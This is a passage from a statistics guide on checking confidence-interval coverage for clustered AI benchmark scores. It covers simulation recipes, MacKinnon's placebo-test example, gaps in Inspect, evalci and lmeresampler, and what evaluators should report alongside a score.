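MacKinnon recommends what the paper calls a targeted Monte Carlo experiment, which keeps the real clusters and generates only new outcomes. For right-or-wrong answers, a beta distribution can supply the cluster accuracies. To give them mean p and intraclass correlation ρ, its two parameters should be

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

With p = 0.72 and ρ = 0.2, for example, a is 2.88 and b is 1.12. The simulation has six steps:

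1. Set p to the observed score and ρ to the estimated intraclass correlation.
2. For each cluster, draw an accuracy p_i from the beta distribution.
3. For each cluster, draw n_i answers, each right with probability p_i.
4. Compute the interval exactly as for the real data.
5. Record whether the interval contains p, on which side it misses, and how wide it is.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 500 times. The share of intervals that contain p is the estimated coverage.

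If the true coverage is 0.95, the estimate from 500 repetitions has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/500), or about 0.01. A result between 0.93 and 0.97 is therefore compatible with correct coverage. MacKinnon suggests deciding in advance how much error is tolerable, and gives 0.945 to 0.955 as an example. Checking a range that narrow takes about 7,600 repetitions, which reduces the standard error to 0.0025.

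The direction in which intervals miss the true score matters most near a perfect score, where a method can have good overall coverage but almost always miss in the same direction. If several methods have acceptable coverage, the evaluator should choose the one with the narrowest intervals before seeing how the choice affects the ranking of models.

The recipe resembles the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, but it uses the accuracy, correlation and cluster sizes of one benchmark. The correlation is the least certain of these. In an example by Loy and Korobova with 960 simulated beetles from 12 populations, the estimated intraclass correlation was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.47. An evaluator should therefore repeat the simulation with several correlations, including some from similar benchmarks if the estimate is zero. It is better to estimate the correlation with a mixed model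 than to work backwards from the clustered standard error, which in the running example would give about 0.11 on average instead of 0.20.

If the accuracy is high, the evaluator should also vary it in the simulation, trying values such as 0.99 and 0.95 rather than 1. With p = 1, every simulated answer is right and every interval that includes 1 succeeds.

These steps assume that the clusters are a sample from a larger population. To test an interval for the existing clusters only, the evaluator draws the p_i once, keeps them for all repetitions, and checks whether each interval contains their weighted average.

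### A run in which accuracy falls with size

A second run tests coverage when the AI model does worse on large clusters. The evaluator chooses a mean accuracy m(n) that falls with cluster size n and uses it in place of p in the beta distribution. Since this trend already creates differences between clusters, ρ should be lower than in the first run.

In every repetition, the evaluator also draws D new cluster sizes, with replacement, from the observed list. If the sizes stayed fixed, the trend would be the same in every repetition, but the clustered standard error would include it as chance variation. Coverage would then look better than it would be for a new set of clusters.

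The two means now have different true values, calculated from the original sizes:

question-weighted mean = Σ n_i m(n_i) / N

cluster-weighted mean = Σ m(n_i) / D

In the running example, setting m to 0.40 for the cluster of 40 and to 0.80 for the rest gives a mean of 0.64 when questions are weighted equally and 0.76 when clusters are weighted equally. The evaluator should check each interval against the mean it is intended to contain. This run matters most for PREB and for Bayesian models that assume size and accuracy are unrelated.

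### What a targeted simulation can reveal

MacKinnon applied the approach to a study of whether meeting successful women economists led female students to take another economics course. The 627 students were in 12 classes of 12 to 104, and only four of the classes had students who met the role models. Different methods gave p-values from about 0.01 to 0.10 for the same effect. MacKinnon simulated new outcomes with different intraclass correlations and ran a placebo test that kept the real outcomes but randomly reassigned which students in those four classes had met the role models. The table gives the results as coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

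| Method | Simulated, correlation 0 | Simulated, correlation 0.25 | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring clusters | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Clustered standard error, t with 11 degrees of freedom | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Jackknife, t with 11 degrees of freedom | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Cluster bootstrap of the t-statistic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The most widely used clustered method did worst in the placebo test, and the cluster bootstrap was too cautious throughout. MacKinnon concluded that there was probably very little correlation within classes, and that methods that ignore clustering were the most reliable here. These figures are for a treatment effect, which is harder to estimate than an average. They are therefore not a sound basis for ranking methods for a benchmark score, but they do show why one value of ρ is not enough.

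An evaluator can also run a placebo test when an experiment assigns two prompt formats to whole passages. The evaluator keeps the real scores, reassigns the formats at random, and counts how often the interval for the difference excludes zero. This preserves any correlation in the real scores. Ten passages, with five for each format, allow only 252 assignments, so the evaluator can try them all.

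### What the software does and lacks

Inspect has the most complete options for a benchmark score, but clustering is off by default. In one example, UK AISI clusters GPQA by category, which makes sense only if a new edition of the benchmark might cover other categories.

According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* reference, Inspect also offers a Wilson interval that uses the effective sample size and a t correction. For a perfect score, it uses the actual number of questions instead. With ten clusters of ten questions, the lower end would then be at least 0.95. With the same t correction, the effective sample size for an intraclass correlation of 0.2 would give a lower end of about 0.87.

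Inspect has some other gaps:

- Each metric accepts only one cluster field, so there is no built-in interval for crossed questions and templates.
- The separate function for a bootstrap standard error has no cluster option. Users who want the cluster bootstrap need the confidence interval function.
- Inspect can average the group scores to give a cluster-weighted mean, but the standard error beside it is still for the question-weighted mean. An ordinary t interval calculated from the cluster averages would fit the cluster-weighted mean.
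- If a user turns off the averaging of repeated runs, the plain standard error treats every run as a separate question.
- None of the built-in metrics uses the jackknife or the Bell–McCaffrey correction, which matter when one cluster dominates.

The Python library evalci implements the cluster bootstrap as `cluster_ci`. The library's Wilson and exact binomial intervals assume independent answers, so Chandrahas directs users with correlated scores to `cluster_ci` or the bootstrap methods. The paired permutation test also ignores clusters, because it flips the sign of each question's score difference separately. The paper does not describe a clustered version of that test or a mixed-model bootstrap. Chandrahas checked the coverage of the bootstrap intervals with 200 simulated trials. The resulting coverage estimate has a standard error of about 0.015, so the check can catch a serious programming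 error but not a small shortfall in coverage.

The R package *lmeresampler* offers the parametric, residual, whole-cluster, wild and REB bootstraps. Version 0.2.4 (Loy, Steele and Korobova, 2023), still the version covered by the manual built in June 2026, predates PREB, so its REB-1 still has the original flaw with unequal clusters. REB works only for two-level models, such as questions within passages. For logistic mixed models, the package offers the whole-cluster, residual and parametric bootstraps. For crossed effects, it offers only the parametric bootstrap, and Loy and Korobova warn that the results may not be optimal.

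Tho and colleagues published their paper's code on GitHub in the Proportional-and-Modified-REB repository. PREB is still limited to linear mixed models.

Stata users have better tools for dominant clusters. MacKinnon describes summclust, which computes the effective number of clusters, the leave-one-out estimates and the jackknife standard error, and boottest, which runs the wild cluster bootstrap. Both work on regressions, but regressing the scores on only a constant gives the question-weighted mean, so an evaluator can export benchmark scores to Stata and run either tool on them.

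### What to report beside the score

Readers need enough information to judge the interval and, ideally, to recalculate it. For the AI model in the running example, a report might read:

> The question-weighted score is 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.89 (Wilson formula with Bell–McCaffrey variance, 3.4 degrees of freedom). The 100 questions come from 10 passages, which have 1 to 40 questions each and are treated as a sample of passages. The effective number of passages is 4.2. The score is 0.80 without the largest passage, and the passage-weighted mean is 0.76.

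The evaluator should also report the estimated intraclass correlation, the number of runs per question, and the simulated coverage with the values of p and ρ used in the simulation. For a bootstrap interval, the evaluator should also state how many resamples they drew and which units they resampled.

Evaluators also need to count missing results. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that Inspect leaves samples that are unscored or have errors out of the denominator. If one answer is right, one is wrong and two have no score, the reported accuracy is 50%, but it could have been from 25% to 75% if all four had been scored.

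The most useful addition is a file with every question's score and cluster label. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU using only their published overall accuracies, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Chandrahas argues that question-level data could only reduce the number of non-significant gaps, because pairing the models' answers would make the test more powerful. But if the subjects are a sample, clustering by subject could increase the number, as happened on MMLU-Pro. An evaluator cannot tell from overall accuracies alone which effect is larger.
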